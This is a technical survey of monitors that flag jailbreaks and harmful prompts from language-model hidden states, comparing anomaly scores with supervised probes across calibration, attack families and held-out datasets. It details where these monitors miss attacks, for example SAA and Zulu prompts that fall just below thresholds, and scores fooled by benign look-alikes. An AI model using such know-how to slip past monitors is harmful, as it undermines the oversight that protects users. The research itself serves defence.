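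The two collections differed in ways that an operator might overlook. Only 46% of Karne's WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS-Chat prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS-Chat prompts contained markers in place of deleted personal details. Thresholds strict enough to flag only 1% of LMSYS-Chat prompts flagged just 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat prompts. Karne also had 344 harmful requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. A probe on hidden states missed 259 of them with the threshold set on WildChat and 328 with the threshold set on LMSYS-Chat.

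A change in the model can increase false alarms just as a change in the prompts can. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that a fixed 1% threshold flagged up to 15.12% of benign prompts after an update, while AUROC changed by at most 0.0058.

*SpecGuard* (2026), a paper on backdoor detection, describes a similar pattern when the prompts change. Its scores for ordinary inputs varied between tasks such as mathematics, coding and summarizing, but inputs with the trigger still stood out on average. The paper recommends recalibrating on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for each task. This works well when only the threshold is wrong, but less well when harmful and benign scores also overlap more, as in GradSafe's results on WildChat.

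### The cost of recalibrating

With thresholds set on ToxicChat prompts, MTK flagged 3.2% to 5.4% of other ToxicChat prompts, close to the intended 5%. Its average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. After recalibration, the average was 60.8% on Mistral and 55.4% on Vicuna.

Detection rates also fell for the other detectors that used harmful examples. The linear probe's average fell by 20 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model, and GradSafe's by 8 to 40. Recalibration instead raised HiddenDetect's detection rate on Mistral, from 3.7% to a still very low 9.4%, because its threshold from Dolly had been too strict for real prompts.

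Recalibration did not change the attacks or their scores, so these losses do not mean that the detectors got worse. The earlier rates depended on thresholds that would have flagged a large share of legitimate users. The gap also shows that attacks are harder to distinguish from real prompts than from Dolly prompts, at least at the strict thresholds that matter. An evaluation that uses Dolly for both calibration and testing would miss both problems because its false-positive rate would look correct and its detection rate excellent.

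Tehabsim and colleagues' results for MTK differ from the original ones, and the difference is unresolved. In their tests, MTK with a ToxicChat threshold caught only 18 of the 42 nanoGCG prompts on Llama-2 (43%), even though Zhang and colleagues also used benign ToxicChat prompts in their main evaluation. The released code leaves out the original method for setting thresholds, so Tehabsim and colleagues could not reproduce the original setting exactly.

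### How a high AUROC can hide a failure

The averages hide large differences between families. The table shows MTK's AUROC and, after the slash, its detection rate with a 5% threshold from ToxicChat.

| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
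| AutoDAN | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936 / 76.8% | 0.956 / 82.8% | 0.977 / 90.6% | 0.939 / 72.6% |

MTK caught only 57 of 500 SAA prompts on Llama-2, despite an AUROC of 0.942. Its threshold flagged 27 of 500 benign ToxicChat prompts, a realized false-positive rate of 5.4%. With the threshold lowered enough to flag 38 benign prompts (7.6%), MTK would catch all 500 SAA prompts.

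The remaining 443 SAA prompts therefore had scores in a narrow band that contained only 11 of the 500 benign prompts. A typical SAA prompt scored higher than about 94% of benign prompts, which gives an AUROC of about 0.94. But to raise an alarm at a 5% false-alarm budget, a prompt has to score higher than about 95% of benign prompts, and nearly all the SAA prompts fell just short of that.

If both sets of scores had followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would have meant a detection rate of about 73% at this false-positive rate. The actual scores were packed so tightly that a small change in the threshold could move the detection rate to almost any value. An operator who drew another calibration set from the same traffic might get a quite different result for SAA on Llama-2. The failure was more stable on Llama-3, where MTK would miss nearly all SAA prompts at any threshold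 with a false-positive rate close to the budget.

The SAA prompts in the main test all contain the same harmful request with different suffixes, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a second set with 850 distinct requests. With the suffixes, MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, so the weakness extended beyond the original request. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, but only 6.7% on Vicuna.

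The ranks that MTK uses may explain this. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, an SAA prompt had fewer malicious reference prompts among its nearest neighbors than an ordinary benign prompt did, so it looked more benign by this measure. MTK's isolation forest can respond to unusually low ranks as well as unusually high ones, which may be why SAA prompts still scored above most benign prompts, but the difference was too small to push their scores over the threshold. On Mistral, SAA prompts had more malicious neighbors than benign prompts did, and MTK detected them.

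Poor coverage of individual families also occurred outside MTK. Of the 16 pairings of model and internal detector, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20%. Nine still did when SAA was left out, and Zulu was such a family in eight of those nine.

Some other failures were visible in the AUROC. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama-3, so it ranked nearly all of these attacks below benign prompts. An operator using MTK on Llama-2 could detect SAA attacks by accepting a few more false alarms, but no useful threshold would make HiddenDetect catch them on Llama-3.

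### Detection at a 1% budget

The team repeated the tests with a budget of 1%. The table gives average detection over the twelve families.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

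No detector that reads the model's internals averaged more than 41.6%. MTK's best result was 36.9%, on Vicuna, but its actual false-positive rate there was 2.0%, so the result would probably have been lower at a rate of 1%.

Windowed perplexity caught about as many attacks as MTK on the two Llama models, although its AUROC was far worse. On Llama-3, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.962 and caught 17.4% of attacks, while perplexity had 0.595 and caught 16.0%. Perplexity is almost useless against fluent jailbreaks, which pulls its AUROC towards 0.5, but it reliably detects some attacks with strange suffixes. At the 1% false-positive budget, it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, while MTK caught almost none. An operator could run both, but would have to divide the budget between them.

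### Changing the reference prompts

MTK's results also depend on which 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts it uses as reference data. A random seed determines the selection, and the released code specifies one seed for each model. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 or 51 seeds per model, including the released one. The average AUROC changed little, but detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3% and 100% for the released seed. The released seeds also produced the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2, so a typical selection of reference prompts would give somewhat worse results. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds.

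A new seed also changes the test prompts and the isolation forest, so the team kept those fixed and redrew only the reference prompts. Detection of SAA on Mistral still ranged from 0% to 100%. In other cases, the differences between selections were sometimes no larger than the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts, so the reference data may not always have been the main source of variation.

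The team then tried to close the gap by replacing 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they instead replaced the same 200 with other ordinary harmful prompts. After each change, they refitted the isolation forest and set a new 5% threshold. The table shows detection of SAA before the slash and average detection of the other eleven families after it. Each figure is an average over three selections of reference prompts.

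| Replacement | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Ordinary harmful prompts | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| Prompts in the style of SAA | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new reference prompts raised SAA detection from about 1% or less to 100%, while the control had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the content of the reference data caused the change. However, detection of the other families fell by about six or seven percentage points on both models. On Llama-2, it was no lower than in the control.

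The attempted repair failed on Mistral. SAA detection fell slightly, and detection of the other families dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%. With two altered versions of the SAA-style prompts, detection of the other families averaged 12.0% and 13.8%, while SAA detection was 33.9% and 0%. For Mistral, unlike the other models, the released code compares new prompts with reference prompts from a neighboring layer. Tehabsim and colleagues left this unchanged and did not test whether it contributed to the failure.

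Improving detection of one attack family can reduce detection of another because all the families share one score and one threshold. Adding SAA-style prompts means removing others that may have been close to different attacks. It also changes the ranks of benign prompts, and if those ranks become more varied, the threshold may have to rise to keep false positives at 5%. A developer who adds examples of each new jailbreak therefore has to retest the old ones, and also loses MTK's advantage of needing no jailbreak examples.

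Even a few faulty reference prompts can affect the results. The malicious reference data for Llama-2 contained three incorrectly formatted prompts, which often ranked close to SAA prompts. Over 50 selections, SAA's AUROC tended to rise with the number of faulty prompts included (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC. The faulty prompts had made MTK look better at ranking SAA prompts, but they had little to do with its low detection rate at the 5% threshold.

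### Older models and published attacks

All four models in the main study have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. Karne's results suggest that calibration is still a problem for newer and larger models, although the excess was smaller and both collections in that test came from real users. The exact weaknesses by family are less likely to hold for other models, since they differ greatly between these four. The team adapted HiddenDetect throughout and GradSafe for models other than Llama-2, so the tables do not fairly rank the original methods.

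The attacks were published prompts that nobody had adjusted to avoid these detectors, and attackers who adapt are harder to detect. ToxicChat and WildChat are only stand-ins for the traffic of a particular service, which might have more programmers, students or speakers of other languages.

The detection rates count attack prompts, whether or not the model would have given a harmful answer. Some of the prompts that a detector caught or missed may therefore have posed no danger. Tehabsim and colleagues tried to measure harm with automatic graders but found the labels unreliable. When they read 40 answers that the HarmBench grader had marked as harmful, only three contained help that someone could act on.

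## Why unusual does not mean harmful

Calibrating on real traffic can bring an anomaly detector's false-positive rate close to its budget, but it does not ensure that the detector catches misuse. For that, three assumptions have to hold:

1. Ordinary use is nearly all benign, so hidden states that are common in ordinary use are a sign of a benign request.
2. Harmful requests produce hidden states that differ from those of ordinary use.
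3. The anomaly score rises because of that difference, and rarely for any other reason.

### Four requests

Suppose a user asks for a friendly text message that persuades an elderly man to share his bank security code. The request is harmful, but it is plainly worded and people ask for friendly messages every day, so its hidden states may look ordinary. That would break the second assumption. If the fitting data include similar scams that nobody noticed, the first assumption fails too. Plainly worded harmful requests often score low, as they did with LCF on Llama-3-8B and with the plain distance scores in Ganguly and colleagues' tests.

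A harmless request can score high because of the language it is written in. Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe in Faroese. The detector's fitting data probably contain almost no Faroese, so a score that measures distance from those data is likely to be high. Adding Faroese prompts to the fitting data should stop this false alarm, but the operator would have to do the same for every rare language, dialect and notation.

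A third user pastes in a 200-page lease and asks for a summary. The length and legal vocabulary make the prompt unusual. A harmful question hidden on page 90 would probably change the score much less than the rest of the lease does, so the monitor would tend to flag both versions of the document or neither.

The last user is a novelist who wants a scene in which one character poisons another. Some harmful requests have the same subject, so their hidden states may be similar. An operator could add plenty of violent fiction to the fitting data to make such scenes look ordinary, but a real request for help with a poisoning, disguised as fiction, might then look ordinary too.

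### No score is best for every kind of anomaly

If a developer assumes nothing about what anomalies look like, no score is best at detecting them. Suppose two monitors each flag 5% of benign traffic, but not the same 5%. The first monitor catches all misuse and the second catches none if the misuse falls entirely among inputs that only the first flags, and the result is reversed if it falls entirely among inputs that only the second flags. The developer cannot tell from benign data alone which monitor is better.

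Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For an input x,

P(harmful | x) = P(harmful) × p(x | harmful) / p(x)

The density of all traffic at x is p(x), and the density of harmful inputs there is p(x | harmful). A density-based detector estimates only p(x), which is nearly the same as the benign density when misuse is rare. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that p(x) alone generally gives no information about the ratio of p(x | harmful) to p(x). Flagging the inputs with the lowest density is the best rule if harmful inputs are spread evenly over the space, but there is no reason to expect that they are.

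In one example, ordinary data follow a bell curve centered at 0 and anomalies follow one centered at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary data flags points far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the center of the ordinary data far below 0 flags the largest values and reaches 0.92. It does better only because the anomalies happen to lie above 0. If they were centered at −2 instead, its AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the perfect model's would stay at 0.86.

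Li and colleagues found a similar effect in the features of an image classifier. They fitted a Gaussian to each class, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with one that has equal variance in every direction. As they did this, the fit to ordinary images got worse, but detection of unusual images steadily improved.

The problem first drew attention in models that learn the density of images directly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that comparing densities could not identify a model's training images or others like them. Some models gave higher densities to images from an unrelated collection than to the images they were trained on.

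### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that such failures remain possible even if a model has learned the density perfectly, because density depends on how the data are represented.

Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so large values are more common than small ones. An engineer could record z = x² or z = x⁴ instead. Each can be converted back to x, so no information is lost. The density in the new coordinate is

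p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|

For z = x², the derivative is 2x, and the density becomes 2x/(2x) = 1 everywhere. For z = x⁴, the derivative is 4x³, and the density becomes 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²).

| Point | Density using x | Density using x² | Density using x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 12.5 |
| x = 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.78 |

The first point looks more unusual than the second when the engineer records x, equally unusual with x², and less unusual with x⁴. Changing the coordinate squeezes the data together in some places and spreads them out in others, but it doesn't change the events or the probability that a measurement falls between the two points.

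Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for nearly any data, a reversible change of coordinates can make the points' densities follow any chosen ranking. The change needs to alter only one coordinate. In two or more dimensions, a reversible change can also swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

Another example needs no artificial change of coordinates. Nearly all pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A density-based detector flags only the grey pixels, even though the white ones stand out to the eye. The black pixels are spread over a range of colors 1,000 times as large as the white ones, so black and white have the same density. Such a detector could likewise miss a batch of nearly identical harmful prompts among benign prompts that vary widely.

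Unlike p(x) alone, the ratio p(x | harmful)/p(x) does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But computing the ratio requires either labelled examples of harmful inputs or a guess about how they are distributed.

Multiplying the hidden states by any invertible matrix, such as a rotation, changes every density by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A Mahalanobis distance refitted after such a change also gives the same scores. Nonlinear changes, such as moving to another layer, can alter the ranking, which may help explain why FreqMask-KM's AUROC differed so much between neighboring layers of LLaMA3 8B.

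### Hidden states as a choice of coordinates

A good reply to this argument is that hidden states use coordinates learned by predicting enormous amounts of text, not arbitrary ones. Texts that call for similar continuations therefore tend to have similar states. Each layer also processes its input largely through matrix multiplications, so directions and distances between states affect what the model does. Raising a coordinate to the fourth power would destroy that structure. The theorem shows that density can mislead in some coordinates, but it does not prove that the coordinates of hidden states are among them.

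Hidden states do make harmful prompts easy to detect when the detector is fitted on examples of them. In Llorente-Saguer's second study, a direction fitted on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts had an average AUROC of 0.982 over 12 models and detected 79.7% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Scores fitted only on benign prompts detected less than 5% from the same hidden states.

A language model has to represent language, genre, subject and tone to predict text, so a score that measures distance from ordinary use responds to all of them. Le Lan and Dinh consider a representation that contains only relevant information, with each axis standing for a meaningful property. Even then, stretching the axes can produce any ranking of densities. They conclude that without some knowledge of the anomalies, nobody can say which representations suit density-based detection.

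Li and colleagues tested four image classifiers, comparing the Mahalanobis distance on all features with a version that used only the most useful principal components, which they chose using the unusual images themselves. This selection raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one model, the 32 components that worked best for one collection of unusual images made detection worse on two others.

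A classifier's features sometimes lacked the information needed to detect unusual inputs. One classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks placed dogs among the cats because its training didn't require it to tell them apart, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Large language models are less likely to fail this way because they learn to distinguish far more things. Irrelevant features are the greater concern, since a model that learns more distinctions also represents more harmless differences that can affect the score.

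### How harm relates to ordinary variation

In Llorente-Saguer's models, the harm direction, which runs from the average benign hidden state to the average harmful one, was 82 degrees from the main direction of benign variation. Nearly any two directions are almost perpendicular in a space of 1,000 dimensions, so this angle is not evidence that harm is separate from ordinary variation. A random direction was 88 degrees from the harm direction, so the main direction of benign variation was slightly more informative about harm than a random one, but still nearly useless.

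The signal for harm was also concentrated in very few directions. Llorente-Saguer removed the harm direction from the hidden states of four instruction-tuned models and trained new detectors on what remained, again with labelled examples. When the detectors used the highest value of each coordinate over all tokens, the average AUROC fell to 0.598, and two of the models were close to 0.5. When they used only the last token, the average fell to 0.780. The new detectors had just 200 training examples, so they may have missed weaker signals.

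The Mahalanobis distance performs worst on such a concentrated signal. These models' hidden states have between 896 and 2,048 dimensions, and a detector cannot identify the one or two directions that matter without harmful examples.

Even one model does not seem to have a single harm direction. The direction found from the highest values over all tokens and the one found from the last token were about 73 degrees apart, although both came from the same layer and formatted prompts. Each also worked well on the other kind of hidden state, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.996. Llorente-Saguer concludes that such a direction depends on how the researcher reads the hidden states, and that researchers should not mistake it for the feature the model uses.

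Training can also move the direction. In Gemma-3, the direction rotated by 73 degrees between the base and instruction-tuned versions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the base model's direction detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the tuned model, compared with 75.1% for the tuned model's own direction. In the other three model families, the direction rotated by between 17 and 39 degrees and detection fell much less.

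### Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones

A detector that is responding to the form of a prompt can seem to detect harm. *What Intermediate Layers Know* provides the clearest example. It measures how a model's uncertainty about the next token changes over a prompt.

1. At a middle layer, multiply each token's hidden state by the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer to predict the next token. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a rough early prediction.
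2. Compute the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is high when many tokens seem about equally likely.
3. Count the share of steps from one token to the next at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down in Llama and Qwen and up in Gemma.

If the entropies of five predictions in Llama are 6, 5, 5.5, 4 and 3, three of the four changes are downward, so the score is 0.75. The method trains no classifier, but finding the typical direction requires harmful examples, so it is not a one-class detector.

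The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The researchers first compared them with prompts from two general benign collections, and then with benign prompts from JailbreakBench, which were written to resemble harmful ones. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Model | General benign prompts | Benign look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
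| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

On all three models, the harmless look-alikes tended to score as more harmful than the harmful prompts, giving an AUROC below 0.5. On Llama, the AUROC for separating the look-alikes from the StrongREJECT prompts was only 0.090. The researchers conclude that the score depends on a prompt's structure, not on whether the prompt is harmful.

The benign prompts that resemble harmful ones include questions about disposing of hazardous medical waste and about approaching immigration authorities after overstaying a visa. Some of the benign labels are debatable. For example, one prompt asks for an email that gets a user to enter login details, which could be phishing. But a few doubtful labels could not explain a fall this large.

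*What Intermediate Layers Know* treats the result as a diagnosis and notes that most benign prompts in deployment are routine. But even a small share of look-alikes can greatly weaken detection at a strict threshold. If look-alikes made up 2% of benign traffic and scored as they did on Llama, overall AUROC would fall only from 0.941 to about 0.929. Keeping the false-positive rate to 1%, however, would require a threshold at or above the look-alikes' median score, and the detector would probably miss most harmful prompts.

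*TERM* also found that results depended on the choice of benign prompts. It used a different measure, the entropy of attention, which is high when a token draws on many earlier tokens about equally. Across ten models, this measure separated harmful prompts from school mathematics problems well over broad ranges of layers, but AUROC was lower in many layers when the benign prompts were harmless instructions. A mathematics problem differs from a harmful request in many ways besides harm, so a detector can tell them apart without responding to harm.

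Detectors can separate some sets of hard benign prompts from harmful prompts well. LatentBiopsy perfectly separated AdvBench from the aggressive-sounding prompts in XSTest. The direction that Llorente-Saguer later fitted on labelled examples had an average AUROC of at least 0.975 against XSTest for each of three harmful collections. One of the later scores fitted on benign prompts alone reached AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.971 against XSTest on two versions of Qwen3.5.

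The last two figures may come from reversed scores, because Llorente-Saguer reversed any benign-only score with an AUROC below 0.5. The AUROC of 0.957 could therefore mean that the XSTest prompt looked more unusual than the harmful one in about 96% of pairs. A developer without labelled harmful prompts would not know to reverse the score.

### Asking how the model produced its output

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid some of these problems by testing whether a model produced its output in an unusual way, even if the input looks ordinary. Suppose a model reviews a program and reports that it is safe. The model might have checked the code, or it might have relied on a comment that someone else had checked it. It would give the same answer through different computations. A detector fitted on cases in which the model checked the code should flag cases in which it relied on such a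 comment.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, introduced the problem in 2022. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, have tested it on models that they trained to answer in two ways. In the first version, the models learned to answer correctly when a question began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". EleutherAI reports that a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, but the detector could have achieved this from the name alone.

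Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the faulty rule. They fitted the detectors on correct answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the names that call for correct answers, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using 12 new names of each kind. Because every name in the test was new, a detector could no longer succeed by flagging unfamiliar names. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

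The team tried scores on three main kinds of data: hidden states, attributions, and the outputs of networks that re-encode the hidden states. An attribution estimates how much the answer would change if the output of a given part of the model were replaced with its average. The table gives average AUROCs, with a dash where the team did not report the combination.

| Data and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
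|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Hidden states, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Normalising flow, its own density | – | 0.581 |
| Normalising flow, Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Hidden states, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbors. Quantum entropy looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the fitting data. Quantum entropy did best, but it needs a large unlabelled batch of test prompts, so it could not catch an anomaly the first time it occurred.

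The detectors did about as well when the faulty rule gave the correct answer as when it gave a wrong one. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, AUROC was 0.828 in the first case and 0.790 in the second, so the detectors were not just detecting wrong answers. They may have detected the use of a different rule, which is the aim of the method, or only the model's recognition of the kind of name in the prompt. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

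The detectors' performance also varied sharply by subject, which the averages don't show. On Llama, the average AUROC over all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for each kind of arithmetic and between 0.42 and 0.53 for each of the other five subjects. Part of the failure on those five was not due to the detectors. On three of them, Llama had not properly learned to use the faulty rule. On a fourth, city populations, the correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, an accidental change that could make any detector less accurate. On the fifth, sentiment, Llama did use both rules, and the detectors still averaged only 0.53.

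### The discouraging follow-up

EleutherAI described the Llama results as discouraging and gave the work lower priority. The group had hoped that a better description of the hidden states would help. A normalising flow learns a reversible map from the hidden states to a simple distribution, but the Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same AUROC after this mapping as before it, both overall and on each subject. Sparse autoencoders did no better.

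The flow's own density did much worse, at 0.581. EleutherAI suspects that the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had moved the hidden states away from the distribution that the flow learned on the original model. If so, the flow also assigned low density to ordinary inputs, which made density a poor way to tell them from anomalous ones.

A simpler measure explained most of the differences in performance: the squared distance between the average hidden states for the two kinds of name, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A change in behavior that matters in practice can therefore change the hidden states too little for any of these scores to detect reliably.

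Attribution is closer to the original idea because it measures what affects the answer. Its scores were less closely related to hidden-state scores, with a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison, and sometimes worked modestly when hidden-state scores did no better than chance. But attribution scores were worse overall, and combining the two did not improve detection.

Even a perfect version of the method would not catch all misuse. A model probably writes a scam message much as it writes any other friendly message, so its computation need not be unusual. Jailbreaks are a more promising target because the model complies with a request it would normally refuse, so its computation must differ in some way from an ordinary refusal. It is less clear whether it also differs from ordinary compliance, and EleutherAI's experiments did not include jailbreaks.

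## Comparison with detectors trained on harmful examples

An anomaly score can catch only misuse that looks unusual. A supervised probe learns from labelled examples what harmful hidden states look like, so it can also catch harm that looks ordinary, such as a plainly worded scam. The usual objection is that the probe will miss kinds of harm absent from its training data. Experiments that withhold data from training partly support this objection, and adding an anomaly score recovers only some of the missed cases.

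### Training a supervised probe

The simplest supervised probe is a logistic regression. For a hidden state h, it computes

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where w contains one weight per coordinate and b is an offset. Each training example has a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. Training looks for the w and b that minimize

−sum over examples of [y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h))]

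usually with a penalty on large weights. A harmful example with p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, and one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6, so training works hardest on confident mistakes.

The weights w define one direction, and moving a hidden state perpendicular to it doesn't change the probe's score. If harmful and benign states are both Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best direction is Σ⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_benign). It comes from subtracting the squared Mahalanobis distance to the harmful mean from the squared distance to the benign mean. The terms quadratic in h cancel, so the difference depends only on the position of h along this direction.

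This explains why the probe usually performs better on familiar harms. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, harmful prompts differed from benign ones by three standard deviations along a single direction, and the Mahalanobis distance caught about 1.3% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. At the same false-positive rate, a probe that has learned the direction and its sign would catch about 75%.

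Suppose a new kind of harm also moves the hidden states by three standard deviations, but in a different direction. If the new direction is at 60 degrees to the learned one, the probe catches about 20% of cases at the same threshold. If the two are perpendicular, it catches 1%, the same as its false-positive rate. The Mahalanobis distance, a one-class score, catches 1.3% whatever the direction, so in this example it detects new and familiar harms equally badly.

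### Holding out a whole dataset

How well a probe detects a new kind of harm depends on how closely that harm resembles the ones it was trained on. Fomin (2026) measured this in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The benign ones included ordinary instructions and Enron emails.

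Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17, then trained a probe on 16 of them and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Each probe was therefore tested on a source it hadn't seen, whereas ordinary cross-validation splits every dataset between training and testing, so the sources are always familiar. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token of the user's message.

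| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the share of pairs in which a benign prompt outscored a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Some of this increase may come from pooling the scores of 17 different probes to calculate the held-out AUROC, because the probes' scales may not match. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too. On Mosscap, the collection of password attacks, it fell from 99.5% when the training data included other Mosscap prompts to 79.4% when it did not. On another dataset, SafeGuard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

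The results varied widely between sources. At a threshold of p = 0.5, the held-out probes on Llama caught 98.9% of the malicious prompts in InjecAgent, 90.8% in AdvBench and 42.8% in HarmBench. The Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none of the InjecAgent prompts. False alarm rates also varied, and on Llama the probes flagged 0.4% of Dolly's instructions and 17.4% of the Enron emails. Supervised probes can therefore also mistake unfamiliar benign text for misuse.

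A held-out dataset may contain the same kind of attack as the training data, only from another source, so Fomin also held out entire categories. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset held out to 44.6% with the whole category held out. For jailbreaks it fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%, and for indirect injections from 62.3% to 61.6%. Training on similar attacks from other sources had apparently helped very little in these two categories.

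### Dataset quirks

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A probe can therefore label prompts from these 11 datasets correctly just by identifying their source. The sources are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset 89.1% of the time from the hidden states and 96.6% of the time from sparse features. Every Mosscap prompt, for example, comes with the same system prompt about protecting a password.

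To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin retrained a probe on sparse features with each dataset left out in turn. For each feature j, the retention is

r_j = smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

A retention near 1 means the feature is useful whichever datasets are present. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin removed a single dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 on Llama and 22 on Gemma had a retention below 0.5. Fomin's examples of such shortcuts include email formatting, which points to Enron, and code patterns that identify certain injection datasets. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones. The other six separated the two classes well in the full data, so simply checking how often they were active would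 not have revealed the problem.

The cut-off of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary, and other reasonable values give a share of shortcuts between 14% and 56%. The shortcuts also do not fully explain the poor results on new datasets. Removing all 14 changed AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the poor results.

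Removing information about the source more thoroughly reduced accuracy. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, overall accuracy fell by 1.75 percentage points, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email injections but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that indicate harm. None of Fomin's seven remedies improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

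*False Sense of Security* reports a similar problem with probes that detect malicious requests. Its controlled experiments indicate that the probes learned trigger words and the phrasing of instructions more than harmful meaning. A simple classifier based on short sequences of words did about as well as the probes, which suggests that they did not rely on a deeper understanding of intent.

Fomin also classified prompts using distances instead of learned weights, by comparing each prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the average malicious and average benign hidden states. When a dataset was held out from training, this method had an accuracy of 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. It flagged fewer Enron emails but did much worse on two sets of indirect injections. The method uses malicious examples, so it is not a one-class detector, but the result is a reason not to assume that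 distances generalize better than learned weights.

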